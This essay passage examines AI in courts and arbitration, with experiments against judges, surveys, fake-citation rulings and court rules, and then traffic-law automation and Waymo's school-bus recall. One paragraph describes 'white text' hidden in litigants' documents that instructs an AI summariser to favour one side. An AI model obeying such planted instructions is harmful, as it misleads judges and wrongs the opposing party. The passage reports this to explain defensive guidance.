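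*Silicon Formalism* defends using an invented case because researchers can vary one factor at a time and know which answer the law requires, while a real judgment may already be in the model's training data. Published cases are also a poor sample of what courts do, since most disputes end without a published opinion. These are good reasons to run the experiment, but they don't make its result representative. The experiment may also have the training-data problem, since Klerman and Spamann's article appeared more than a year before GPT-5.

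The judges were also working in unusual conditions. Norton says she normally reads the briefs, does her own research and discusses the issues with her law clerks, and that hearing the evidence and arguments has often changed her mind. In the laboratory, the judges worked alone, without a clerk to point out that South Dakota had given up the old rule. A judge with clerks might do better than 77%, and a judge assisted by GPT-5 might do better still, but neither experiment tested a judge working with GPT-5.

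### Posner's doubts about replacement

The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that Posner named three obstacles to replacing judges in his April 2026 Ryerson Lecture, an annual address at his university.

One obstacle, which Tasioulas also raises, is that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision. The same may be true of judges. In the war-crimes experiment that Posner borrowed, the judges' written reasons left out the factor that best predicted their decisions.

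Judges also work within an institution. They answer to higher courts, deal with courts elsewhere and respond to political and social pressure, and Posner thinks this setting would be hard to reproduce artificially. The laboratory removed most of it for the human judges too, so their poor compliance with the law there may overstate how freely they depart from it when an appeal court can review their decisions. Keeping human judges for appeals, as in the proposal for England's county courts, would preserve some of the institution, though the model would not feel rebuked when a higher court reversed its decision.

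The last obstacle is what Posner calls the paradox of the official story. Judges publicly justify their decisions by citing legal rules, but experience, values and circumstances also shape what they decide. A model trained on published opinions learns the justifications but misses these other influences. This would explain the formalism well, but it may not be a permanent limit. In *The Predictable Court*, Stiglitz (2026) trained a model on fifteen years of US Supreme Court material to learn the individual justices' preferences. It predicted the outcome of 82% of the cases in a recent term. So a model can learn some of the influences that opinions omit, although predicting a justice's vote is different from having a good reason for it.

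Posner credits AI with recognising recurring patterns of facts and writing opinions that are hard to tell from human ones. He expects judges to rely on it more and more behind the scenes but still decide close cases themselves. When a case could go either way, he would rather have a human "flip the coin so we can argue about it".

In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, Kieffaber imagines a new country where a state-run model applies every law. Citizens can ask the model whether an action is legal before they take it, and its answer binds the court. He argues that textualists, who think judges should follow the words of a law as written, ought to welcome this system, because he takes predictability to be their only aim. Many textualists would deny that, since they also appeal to democracy and the constitution. The thought experiment also assumes a perfect model that always interprets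 the same words the same way.

### Asking a chatbot what words mean

That assumption matters for a more modest use of AI, in which a judge decides the case but asks a model what a disputed word means. Judge Newsom began the debate in the 2024 *Snell* case with his question about "landscaping" and the trampoline. He asked it in a concurrence, a separate opinion by a judge who agrees with the result, and the answer did not decide the case. Later that year, in *United States v. Deleon*, he asked several models about the phrase "physically restrained" and compared their replies.

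Newsom cautiously suggests that judges who look for a text's ordinary meaning should consider whether language models might help. The models are attractive because they have learned from far more everyday writing than any judge has read, and asking them a question costs almost nothing. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes another use, by Judge Joshua Deahl of the District of Columbia's appeal court. In an animal-cruelty case, he tested a claim about common knowledge by asking a model whether a dog would come to harm if its owner left it in a parked car for more than an hour in 98-degree heat. That question is safer than one about ordinary meaning because a vet could check the answer.

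In the fullest critique, *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein argue that this use of AI has to overcome two separate problems. The reliability gap is that small changes to the question, the settings or the model can reverse the answer, often in ways that would change who wins. The epistemic gap is that even a perfectly stable answer might not measure what ordinary readers understand. They compare it to a survey that asks people who eat breakfast cereal how hot the sun's surface is, which would measure what people think rather than the temperature, however large and careful it was.

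Evidence for the reliability gap is fairly strong, at least for older models. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) asked a range of models about the ordinary meaning of legal language, varied the wording of the questions, and compared the answers with human judgments. No model was consistent across wordings, and some gave the same answer to almost every question. Agreement with people was moderate at best, and was highest for the larger models trained to follow instructions.

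Better models may therefore narrow the reliability gap, but the epistemic gap could remain. After a chatbot's initial training, developers tune it to give answers that suit users, so it no longer simply reflects how people write. In Stanford Law School's *All rise for JudgeGPT*, Stanford law professor Daniel Ho calls it a mistake to treat ChatGPT or Claude as "a lookup engine for American English". *Against AI Jurisprudence*, by Pruss and Allen, also disputes the claim that a model gives judges objective evidence of what a law means.

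Improving the model would not remove another problem. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* points out that asking for the ordinary meaning of a word assumes it has a single one. If half of all readers would call an ambulance a "vehicle" under a park's ban on vehicles and half would not, the accurate answer is that the word is ambiguous. The judge then has to decide on other grounds, and a confident answer from the model hides that choice.

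Critics of Newsom sometimes compare the chatbot with an ideal method that judges don't have, since a judge who relies on their own sense of a word consults only one person. Grimmelmann and colleagues suggest a more useful comparison, with the consumer surveys that courts accept in trademark disputes. Courts came to accept those surveys because they met agreed standards for whom to ask and how. A court could also require a model to meet agreed standards, starting with proof that its answers match those of ordinary readers on questions researchers have already asked them.

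### Rewording, roles and disputed facts

Newer models have replaced those in the original experiments, and published comparisons with judges lag behind the latest releases. *Judge AI* (2026), the current version of the war-crimes paper, reports reruns on later models. Most of these can read the whole file, whereas GPT-4o needed summaries, and half of those that could read it all showed a sympathy effect. The paper still concludes that the models decide more like students than like judges. But the mixed result undermines the idea that formalism is built into language models, and a court's choice of model could change how it treats a sympathetic defendant.

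A short instruction can have a similar effect. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes tests of how readily models choose to break a contract. Telling Claude Opus 4.1 to act as the client's attorney raised its rate of choosing breach by 24.4 percentage points, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 21 points. It made no difference to GPT-5, which was already choosing breach as often as it could. Advising a client differs from judging, but a court could not assume that every model would respond the same way to being told to "act as a judge".

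Language models can give different answers to the same legal question. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), researchers asked models 500 difficult legal questions 20 times each. Claude 3.5 named different winners on 10.6% of the questions and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. The paper cites a Virginia judge who lost his post after settling a custody dispute with a coin toss. These are old models and deliberately hard questions, so the rates are weak evidence of how a model would handle a routine case today. They still show why a model with a perfect score on a clear problem, like the car accident, also needs to be tested on close ones.

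Most trials also depend on disputed facts, which both of Posner and Saran's experiments left out. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) used six simplified Polish criminal cases, each with one passage suggesting guilt and another suggesting innocence. GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and a group of people that included judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers rated the chance of guilt from 1 to 10. The incriminating passage came last half the time, and some raters also had to give a provisional rating after the first passage. The order should make no difference, because the evidence is the same.

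| Average final guilt rating | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rating, incriminating evidence first | 3.54 | 4.79 | 4.54 |
| One rating, incriminating evidence last | 4.77 | 5.02 | 5.38 |
| Two ratings, incriminating evidence first | 4.24 | 4.75 | 4.00 |
| Two ratings, incriminating evidence last | 6.04 | 5.35 | 5.77 |

Ratings from people, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 all depended more on what came last. With a single rating, the order shifted people's ratings by 0.84 points, GPT-4o's by 1.23 and GPT-5.2's by 0.23. Asking for a provisional rating increased the effect in all three, which matters for any court that might have software assess a case in stages. Telling GPT-4o to take its time and reason carefully reduced the effect but did not remove it.

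GPT-5.2 was therefore more consistent than the people, which is a real advantage, but this doesn't show that it was more accurate. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) calls for the same caution. It found that every model it tested stayed closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges did. Almost any method that varied little, without leaning strongly towards harshness or leniency, would do well by that measure, and if the judges were too harsh on average, the benchmark is too harsh as well. To find out whether a model is better than a judge at deciding whom to believe, researchers would need cases in which they knew what had happened, with witnesses to watch as well as summaries to read, much as Volokh proposed in 2019.

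## What do judges and arbitrators now hand to AI?

Many judges started using language models at work before anyone had run tests like that. In the United States, federal judges mostly report using AI for research and reading, and very few say that it drafts their rulings. Private arbitration has gone further, and one service has AI write the first draft of the decision. Some judges and arbitrators have issued rulings that cite nonexistent cases. Courts have begun to write rules on what judges may delegate to AI.

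### A survey of US federal judges

The best American figures come from *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026). In December 2025, the researchers emailed a short survey to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeal judges. Of the 112 who answered, more than 60% had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. They preferred tools built for lawyers. About 38% had used the AI research features of Westlaw, a legal database, compared with 29% for ChatGPT.

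| What judges use AI for | Share of judges |
|---|---|
| Legal research | 30.0% |
| Reviewing documents | 15.5% |
| Drafting documents not filed in cases, such as letters | 7.3% |
| Informing decisions | 4.5% |
| Drafting documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions | 1.8% |
| Making decisions | 1.8% |

The last two rows represent two judges each. The survey did not define "make decisions", so the two judges who chose it may have meant anything from scheduling a hearing to deciding who won. Fifteen judges, including three weekly users, reported using one of the listed tools but chose "I don't use AI in my work" two questions later. Some judges evidently don't count occasional use, or an AI feature inside a familiar database, as using AI.

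A response rate of 22.3% leaves a lot of room for error. Jaitley and colleagues give a margin of about nine percentage points either way, but that accounts only for chance in sampling, not for possible differences between judges who replied and those who didn't. If none of the 390 judges who didn't reply had ever used AI at work, the true share of users in the sample would be about 14%, and if all of them had, it would be about 91%. Neither extreme is likely, but judges who are curious about AI may have been keener to answer, and judges who use it may have preferred not to say so. Only six appeal judges replied, and the survey left out state judges, who make up most of the American judiciary. The survey is also a year old, a long time for this technology.

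About 40% of the judges said that others in their chambers used AI for legal research, but several admitted that they didn't know what their staff did with it. One judge described a law clerk who finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. The AI memo cited eleven cases, ten of which were fake.

In the survey, 45.5% of judges said their court administration had provided no AI training, and another 15.7% weren't sure. A third of judges allow AI in their chambers, 20.4% formally forbid it, and 24.1% have no official policy. One judge wrote that anyone caught using it would probably lose their job, so a clerk could be dismissed for something that another judge allows.

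### An arbitrator's first draft

Volokh expected people to trust AI decisions first in arbitration, where the parties choose a private decision-maker instead of a court. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that administers such disputes, opened its "AI Arbitrator" to construction cases that have two parties and need no witnesses. The association's announcement, AAA-ICDR (2025), and a short account by Milo (2026), in *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, describe how a case proceeds:

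1. Both parties agree to use the system and send in their written arguments and documents.
2. The AI reads these submissions and summarises them.
3. Each party checks that the AI has understood its submissions.
4. The AI prepares a draft award, which is the arbitrator's equivalent of a judgment. The association trained it on past construction awards and on examples that experts had labelled.
5. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it if necessary, and authorises the final award.

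The arbitrator seems to have full power to change the draft. According to the association, arbitrators "oversee, revise (if needed), confirm, and authorize each outcome", which covers both who wins and how the award is worded. This is an example of the drafting for signature described earlier.

The parties' check is a good safeguard against mistakes such as the AI misreading an invoice, which a builder can point out before it affects the result. But the parties do this check before the AI has written any reasoning, so only the arbitrator can catch a bad inference or a misreading of the contract.

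It is unknown how well arbitrators check the drafts. The association's announcement contains no figures on how many drafts arbitrators had changed or how many cases the system had handled in testing. The association calls its own service fast and efficient but reports no measured savings. It also plans to extend the system to other industries and larger claims, where a weak check would do more harm.

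The same question arose in a case that Milo, a South African lawyer, worked on as a trainee. In 1999 he assisted an arbitrator and wrote the first draft of the award. The losing company found out from the arbitrator's bill and argued that the arbitrator had delegated the decision to a clerk. South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal rejected this argument because the parties had agreed that an assistant would do substantive work. It said the ultimate question was whether the arbitrator "exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues".

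By that standard the AI Arbitrator looks acceptable, since the parties consent and a human approves the result. But Milo's arbitrator told Milo what he thought of the dispute and how to write the award, then revised the draft. The AI Arbitrator produces a result first, and the human then considers it. Someone who starts with a finished draft has to find a reason to disagree with it, which is a different task from deciding the case.

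### Warnings to judges in China

Chinese courts have also adopted drafting tools and software that checks judges' rulings against past cases. In its 2022 *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence in the Judicial Field*, China's Supreme People's Court encouraged courts to use AI to help generate legal documents and to warn when a ruling deviates from others. The warning software compares a judge's result, such as a two-year sentence, with past results in cases it treats as similar, and flags a large gap. The Supreme People's Court also ruled out letting AI decide in a judge's place, and allowed judges to decline AI assistance.

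These warnings could reduce the kind of inconsistency that Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein found among asylum judges. They can also influence a decision even when the software drafts none of it, because they make it easier to follow the usual pattern than to depart from it. A judge who acts on the one fact that makes a case unusual will tend to trigger a warning, and what counts as a deviation depends on which cases the software classifies as similar. The pressure to conform is greater if the judge's superiors also see the warning.

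### Rulings that cite cases that don't exist

Two divorced parents in Johannesburg disagreed about whether their children should stay at a private school. An acting judge, a lawyer serving temporarily on the bench, ordered that the children stay while the father pursued an appeal. The father challenged that order, and shortly before the hearing his lawyers listed errors in the acting judge's references. In *FJL v TGO* (2026), three judges of the High Court of South Africa unanimously upheld the order.

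The judgment refers to 11 discrepancies, which both sides accepted, although its table lists 12. Some are slips that a tired person might make, such as giving the wrong page of a law report. It is harder to explain that way why one quotation joined text from two cases, or why the acting judge relied repeatedly on a case called *Lubbe v Volkswagon SA*, which does not exist. Fake cases can reach a judgment through lawyers' briefs, but here the lawyers agreed that the mother's counsel had not supplied the incorrect references.

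Two of the judges declined to discuss AI. The third, Ingrid Opperman, wrote that AI was the most plausible explanation for the *Lubbe* case, but she made no finding that the acting judge had used it, because he had not yet had a chance to explain. She reconsidered the dispute using real authorities and reached the same result. She added that if a machine had actually decided the case, she would have found a breach of the father's constitutional right to a hearing before a court. Milo reports that she was sending her judgment to the Legal Practice Council, which regulates South African lawyers, so that it could investigate possible misconduct.

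The case is good evidence that a judge failed to check his sources, but much weaker evidence that he let a machine decide. The fake citations would look the same if a judge had read the file, concluded that the children should stay where they were, and only then asked a chatbot for supporting cases.

South Africa had another example within weeks. In August 2026 a labour commissioner, Menzi Fakude, relied on a non-existent judgment when he allowed six former post office workers to pursue claims for unfair dismissal. Broughton (2026), in *South Africa*, reports that the Labour Court criticised him for apparently using AI without checking it. The reason it treated his ruling as void, though, was that the post office was in business rescue, a procedure that protects a struggling company from legal claims.

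India's Supreme Court has taken a stricter approach. In a July 2026 case that Opperman quotes, it set aside a company tribunal's rulings and the appeal tribunal's rulings confirming them. It held that a decision must be set aside "even if an iota of fake or hallucinated material" enters the process, whether or not the material affected the result. Courts can apply this rule easily because they only need to find the fake material, not work out how much it mattered. But the rule can be hard on the parties. In the Johannesburg case, it would have put the children's schooling back in doubt midway through the school year because of a mistake that neither parent had made.

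According to Milo, news reports in April 2026 said that the Superior Court of Quebec had drawn the conclusion that Opperman avoided. The court reportedly set aside an arbitrator's award because his use of AI meant that he had in effect delegated the decision. Invented authorities had again revealed the use of AI. Inferring delegation from that use is bold unless the court had other evidence, but an arbitrator who cites cases that don't exist gives the losing party a fair reason to doubt that he read the other material he should have.

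### Where courts draw the line

Some courts have tried to separate the tasks judges may hand over from those they must keep. In October 2026 the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary of England and Wales promised, in its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, to use AI "to support but not replace judicial decision-making". Scottish Legal News' *England* summarises the limits. Quebec's courts jointly adopted ten pages of guidelines after a newspaper reported in March that a judge had cited fake cases. *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision*, by the Canadian lawyer Lee (2026), describes the guidelines.

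India's rules are not yet in force. A June notice from the Supreme Court of India, *Seeking views/suggestions of all stakeholders and the general public* (2026), calls them a "preliminary draft", and they were still a draft in late November, according to the Hindi news outlet Jagran. Conventus Law explains that they would take effect only on dates the chief justices choose. The Pioneer's *SC releases draft regulations on use of AI in courts* (2026) quotes the main provisions.

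| | England and Wales | Quebec | India (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses that courts allow or have tested | Summaries, transcription, chronologies, document analysis | Correcting or translating the judge's own text, finding information in specified sources | Case management, scheduling, checking new filings for defects |
| Uses that the rules forbid | Determining outcomes, or displacing a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion | Determining outcomes, legal reasoning, analysing facts, assessing evidence, drafting reasons | Reaching judgments or sentences, deciding whether witnesses are credible |

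All three sets of rules would prohibit a judge from asking a chatbot who should win and copying the answer. They differ most on drafting. Quebec forbids judges to let AI write their reasons, even if the judges intend to check every line. The English judiciary does not allow AI to displace a judge's reasoning, and it requires the judge to review, verify and approve whatever the AI produces. This seems to allow a judge to use an AI draft after properly considering it.

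The Indian draft is less clear. It provides that "no judicial outcome shall be reached through Algorithmic Decision-Making alone", but a judge who signs a judgment drafted by AI could argue that the AI didn't act alone. Another provision bans any use of AI to reach judgments. The courts of the Indian state of Gujarat have a more explicit policy that bars AI from the "substantive drafting" of judgments, according to the Universidad de los Andes' *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Judicial and Court Administration*.

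*Supreme Court Draft AI Rules 2026 Explained*, a guide from the exam-coaching site IAS Gyan, reports that the draft would prohibit AI that predicts whether a defendant will flee or reoffend. If the guide is right and a points-based checklist counts as AI, Indian courts could not use a tool like the Public Safety Assessment, even as advice.

American practice and English guidance also differ on research. It is the most common use of AI among American federal judges, but the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) advises English judges against it, except as a reminder of material they would recognise. They differ partly because the English advice mainly concerns public chatbots, whereas American judges mostly use tools connected to a database of real cases. These tools are less likely to invent cases, but they can still misstate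 what a real case decided or omit the precedent that would have changed the judge's mind.

Even a summary can affect the result. The English guidance warns of "white text", which a litigant hides in a document by, for example, printing it in white on a white page. Software can read this text although people can't see it, and it may contain instructions to present one side's case more favourably. This is one reason English judges must always read the underlying documents themselves.

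Administrative uses of AI aren't always harmless, though the EU's AI Act treats purely administrative tasks more lightly than help with legal decisions. India's draft would let AI help decide which cases come first, which matters greatly to someone in jail awaiting trial. In South Africa, where the judiciary was still finalising its policy in October, a judge had ChatGPT reconcile car payments, Mawson (2026) reports in *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready*. Anyone can check that arithmetic, but in a dispute about how much a borrower owes, the sum could be most of the decision.

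### Drafting without deciding

A judge can use AI to write a judgment and still make the decision. If the judge has read the file, heard the parties, and settled on a result and the reasons for it, they lose little by letting software turn their notes into paragraphs. Judges have long worked this way with clerks. But a judge who has done none of that work can use AI to produce a judgment that looks the same.

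*The right to a human judge*, by the South African law firm Webber Wentzel, argues that a litigant could hardly ever prove the difference. Judges' deliberations are confidential, and courts presume that judges keep their oath unless there is strong evidence otherwise. In the Johannesburg case, the father had a confirmed list of errors but could still offer only a plausible explanation for them. Canadian law creates a similar obstacle. Lee describes a case in which a trial judge had copied large parts of one side's submissions almost word for word. Canada's Supreme Court held that copying doesn't automatically invalidate a judgment, and that the challenger must show that a reasonable person would conclude that the judge had not independently decided the issues. Lee thinks a judgment written with AI would probably fail that test, but the loser would first have to find out that AI had been used.

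Fake citations are now the main clue that a judge has used AI, but they are likely to become rarer as models improve and connect to legal databases. Judges could then delegate more work to AI and leave less evidence of it. At that point, strict rules about fake cases, like India's, will catch careless judges only when they use poor tools.

Disclosure would help, but few courts require it. The English guidance doesn't generally oblige judges to describe the preparatory work behind a judgment, and Quebec's guidelines don't require them to reveal that they used AI. New Zealand explicitly tells its judges that they need not disclose it. Webber Wentzel contrasts this with the Council of Europe's non-binding guidelines, which give parties a right to know which parts of a ruling AI assisted. South Africa may go further. Media reports suggest that its unpublished draft policy would require judges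 to name the tool and explain any material contribution it made to a court document.

A disclosure rule relies on judges to be honest about something that could embarrass them. It also shows only that a judge used a draft, not how carefully the judge used it. Rose (2026) reports in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* that English judges remain "fully accountable" for AI material they approve. But judges generally have immunity from lawsuits over their rulings, so in practice accountability mostly means an appeal or a disciplinary complaint, and both depend on someone noticing a problem.

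Time pressure makes careful review less likely. Lee describes the appeal of a tool that promises to cut four hours of drafting to forty minutes. A judge who still reads all the evidence saves time only on the writing, but writing out an argument is often how people discover that it doesn't work. One federal judge in Jaitley and colleagues' survey worried about editing an employee's work and missing a nuance that would have been obvious to a judge doing the work personally, and thought that AI multiplied this risk.

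Judges could protect themselves by recording their decision and main reasons before they open a machine's draft. This would preserve the order that Milo's arbitrator followed and give an appeal court a record to examine. The experiments described earlier had mixed results on whether deciding first improves accuracy. But the purpose here would be to show that a human had reached a decision, which is valuable even if accuracy doesn't improve.

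The AI Arbitrator can't follow that order without losing much of its speed, but the association could still measure how much the drafts influence arbitrators. Arbitrators would decide a random sample of cases without seeing the draft. Suppose they reached the draft's result in 80% of those cases, while arbitrators who saw the draft approved its result in 98%. The draft would then be changing the outcome in about 18 of every 100 cases, even though a human had authorised every award. If the two figures were nearly equal, the arbitrators would probably be deciding for themselves, and a low revision rate would be no cause for concern.

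## Does driving call for legal judgment?

Tim Wu objects to a self-driving court partly because he thinks driving, unlike judging, has fairly objective measures of success. But drivers also have to apply the law, within seconds and usually alone, and the law does not always give a single answer.

Many traffic laws are rules, such as a speed limit, a red light or a solid centre line, but others are standards. Von Ungern-Sternberg (2017), in *Autonomous Driving*, quotes Michigan's vehicle code, which requires a "careful and prudent speed" that takes account of the traffic, the road surface and the width of the highway. Germany's traffic regulations begin by requiring "constant care and mutual respect". Someone who drives at the speed limit in thick fog may therefore be breaking the law.

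Von Ungern-Sternberg, a legal scholar, thinks traffic law is precise enough for machines to follow. She contrasts it with the law of war, which forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive" compared with the military advantage. She thinks no programmer could work that out in advance. The standards in traffic law mostly concern situations that recur, such as snow, congestion or an approaching ambulance, so engineers can prepare a response to each. When something unforeseen happens, the car can drive defensively, stop, or ask a human for help.

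This is mostly convincing, but a car that stops in a live traffic lane obstructs other people and may endanger them.

### A blocked lane, a solid line and a police officer

Suppose a truck has broken down on a street with one lane in each direction and a solid line between them. A police officer standing beside it is waving on the traffic behind.

A human driver looks for oncoming cars, for anyone who might step out from behind a truck, and for signs that a police officer is signalling to them and not to the cyclist next to them. Self-interest can matter too. *Mind the Gaps*, a 2025 paper on putting the UK's Highway Code into logic, lists what a driver may consider before breaking a rule: the chance of getting caught, the chance of an accident, the time saved and the size of the fine. The paper adds that a driverless car has no driver to hold liable for that decision.

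The officer makes the legal question easier, because in Germany a police officer's signals take precedence over road markings and other traffic rules. But the driver must still take care. A driver who crossed the line and hit an oncoming motorcyclist could not simply blame the officer.

Without the officer, the driver would need some other exception. Von Ungern-Sternberg suggests one that would let driverless cars cross a solid line to get round an obstacle if this endangers nobody. A human driver might instead plead necessity, the defence that someone broke a law to prevent a greater harm. This defence would be weak if the driver was merely late, but stronger if an ambulance was stuck behind the car.

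An engineer has to settle many of these questions before the car ever reaches the truck.

| What a driver judges at the scene | What an engineer settles beforehand |
|---|---|
| Has the truck broken down, or is it waiting for a light? | How long it must stand still, and whether hazard lights count |
| Is the oncoming lane clear? | How far the car must be able to see, and how much time it needs to spare |
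| Is this person a police officer? | Which uniforms and gestures the car should obey |
| Is the officer waving at me? | How confident the software must be before the car moves |
| May I cross the line? | Which rule gives way, and whether a human must approve |

Some of these answers are numbers. If the car has to travel 30 metres on the wrong side of the road to pass the truck, at 5 metres per second, it will take 6 seconds. An oncoming car at 50 km/h covers about 83 metres in that time, so the two cars must start at least 113 metres apart. If a bend limits the view to 130 metres, the car can go with a safety margin of one second, which requires 127 metres, but is stuck behind the truck with a margin of two seconds, which requires 141. A human driver never has to specify the margin, but an engineer must either choose one or train a model that behaves as if it had one.

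Recognising the officer's gesture is a better task for a learned model, since nobody could write down every way of waving. This part of driving still goes wrong. *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (Tsipursky, 2026) notes that NHTSA warned in July 2026 of a pattern of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders.

Germany considered almost the same case when it wrote its law on driverless cars. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), the bill that led to that law, describes an obstacle on a road with a solid line. Human drivers get past by cooperating with oncoming traffic, but the federal government expected that early driverless cars would not always manage this. Under the law, a car that could continue only by breaking traffic rules must put itself in a minimal risk condition. Under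 the bill, the car proposes a manoeuvre, which a human supervisor can approve remotely.

Waymo's cars, by contrast, cross a double yellow line on their own to get around a stopped delivery truck. The German approach leaves the decision about the legal exception to a human, but everyone behind the car may have to wait for it.

Experts interviewed for *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) discussed a car stuck behind a cyclist on a road with a double yellow line. Several thought the car should overtake, partly because waiting could confuse or frustrate other drivers and lead to danger. The danger is worth considering, but frustration alone is a poor reason to overtake, because almost any traffic rule frustrates somebody.

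### Turning traffic law into code

One way to make a car obey the law is to write the law in formal logic. *DriveCombo* (2026), a test of how well AI systems combine traffic rules, turns the rule against overtaking when there is a solid yellow centre line into a short record, with "forbidden" as the rule type, "overtake" as the action, and no numerical limits.

Temporal logic, which describes what must hold over time, can include the exceptions. A simplified rule for the broken-down truck might be:

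**G** (*cross* → (*clear* ∧ (*blocked* ∨ *officer*)))

**G** means "at every moment", the arrow means "only if", ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". In words, the car may cross the solid line only if the oncoming lane is clear and either a stalled vehicle blocks its own lane or a police officer is directing it across. A computer can check a planned or recorded drive against this formula. But the formula does not define "clear" or "blocked", so the designers must exercise much of the judgment when they define those words. If they forget to include the officer, a car that follows the formula will ignore a lawful order to cross.

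Rules can also conflict. Worldcrunch gives the example of a car that has to pull over for an ambulance when the only free space is in front of a fire hydrant. Some researchers deal with this by ranking the rules. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) presents a method that breaks the rules as little as possible when a car cannot satisfy them all. "Lexicographic" means that lower-ranking rules matter only when plans tie on the higher-ranking ones, so a plan that breaks a high-ranking rule loses to one that breaks only lower-ranking rules.

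Suppose a car follows three rules in order of priority: avoid collisions, stay on its own side of the line, and avoid obstructing traffic. If a broken-down truck blocks its lane and no officer is present, the car waits. If the designers swap the last two rules, the car crosses the line once the road is clear, so the order of these rules decides a legal question that a court might debate for a day.

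Safe-distance models turn part of a standard into arithmetic. The best known is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues published in 2017. For a car following another, and leaving out a small allowance for acceleration, the minimum gap is

*vρ* + *v*² / 2*b* − *u*² / 2*B*.

Here *v* is the following car's speed, *u* the speed of the car in front, *ρ* the reaction time, *b* the following car's guaranteed braking, and *B* the hardest braking expected from the car in front. If the assumptions hold and the gap is at least this large, the following car can stop in time.

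The safe following distance depends heavily on the assumptions put into the formula. Suppose both cars are doing 50 km/h, the reaction time is half a second, and the car in front can brake at 8 metres per second squared. If the designers assume that their own car can brake at 4 metres per second squared, it must stay 19 metres back, but if they assume 6, it needs only 11 metres. The formula is exact, but someone still has to choose the braking figure, and so decide how much to rely on good tyres and a dry road.

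A car can also learn from human drivers. Von Ungern-Sternberg thinks it could learn to steer carefully around dropped cargo, even across a solid line. But it could just as easily learn to speed, which is illegal even if drivers often do it. She would therefore require humans to supervise the learning, and every learned rule to be identifiable and explainable. She would exclude any learning method whose results cannot be explained, which would probably rule out much of today's driving software.

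A less demanding approach is to check the model's decisions before the car acts on them, without restricting what the model learns. In *SanDRA* (2025), a language model suggests what the car should do, and a separate program applies reachability analysis, which calculates where vehicles could end up. This can stop a dangerous manoeuvre without explaining why the model suggested it. However, the check can catch only the kinds of mistake that someone has specified in advance.

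Automated driving systems still break quite basic rules. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes tests of 20 systems on real roads with simulated traffic added. In these tests, 85% of the systems illegally crossed lane markings, such as double solid yellow lines, and more than half failed to give way properly to emergency vehicles, pedestrians or others with priority. The paper argues that planning software should separate what is physically possible from what the law allows.

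### Stopped school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals and stay stopped while it shows them. This rule is clear, and Waymo's cars repeatedly broke it.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains the original fault. The cars had features to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025 Waymo released software that changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. Some cars that were stopping for a school bus then classified themselves as blocking it or another priority vehicle, and drove on to get out of the way.

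Both aims were sensible, but the cars put them in the wrong order. No one intended to change how the cars responded to school buses. The older features caused this behaviour only after the new predictions indicated that the cars were in the way.

The first known case of a Waymo car passing a stopped school bus was on 22 September 2025. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after an incident in Atlanta, and reasoned that there had probably been others because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed a fix that gave higher priority to staying stopped for the bus. On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles and reported 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

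The Austin school district documented 19 violations and asked Waymo not to operate during student pickup and drop-off. Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it would comply. Waymo refused to suspend service in school districts because it believed the software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

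But the violations continued. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by US accident investigators, describes one in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus and asked a remote worker whether the bus's signals were active. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. The car may have had the right rule and given it the right priority this time, but it relied on the worker's wrong answer.

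In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it has had no school bus citations since March. That is encouraging, but a citation depends on someone recording the violation and acting on it. NHTSA has not yet decided whether the fix failed.

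Human drivers break this rule too. Five other vehicles, presumably driven by people, passed the Austin bus during the same stop. A fair comparison would require data on how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars and human drivers each encountered, and how many they passed. But Waymo's error was in thousands of cars at once, whereas an impatient driver endangers children at one bus stop. Waymo could also send its correction to all of its cars in under two weeks, which nobody can do with human drivers.

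On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, and NHTSA opened a separate investigation. Investigators cannot settle whether a car met a standard, such as taking enough care, just by checking whether it obeyed a rule, because a car can keep to the speed limit outside a school and still be going too fast for a street full of children.

### Unavoidable harm and everyday margins

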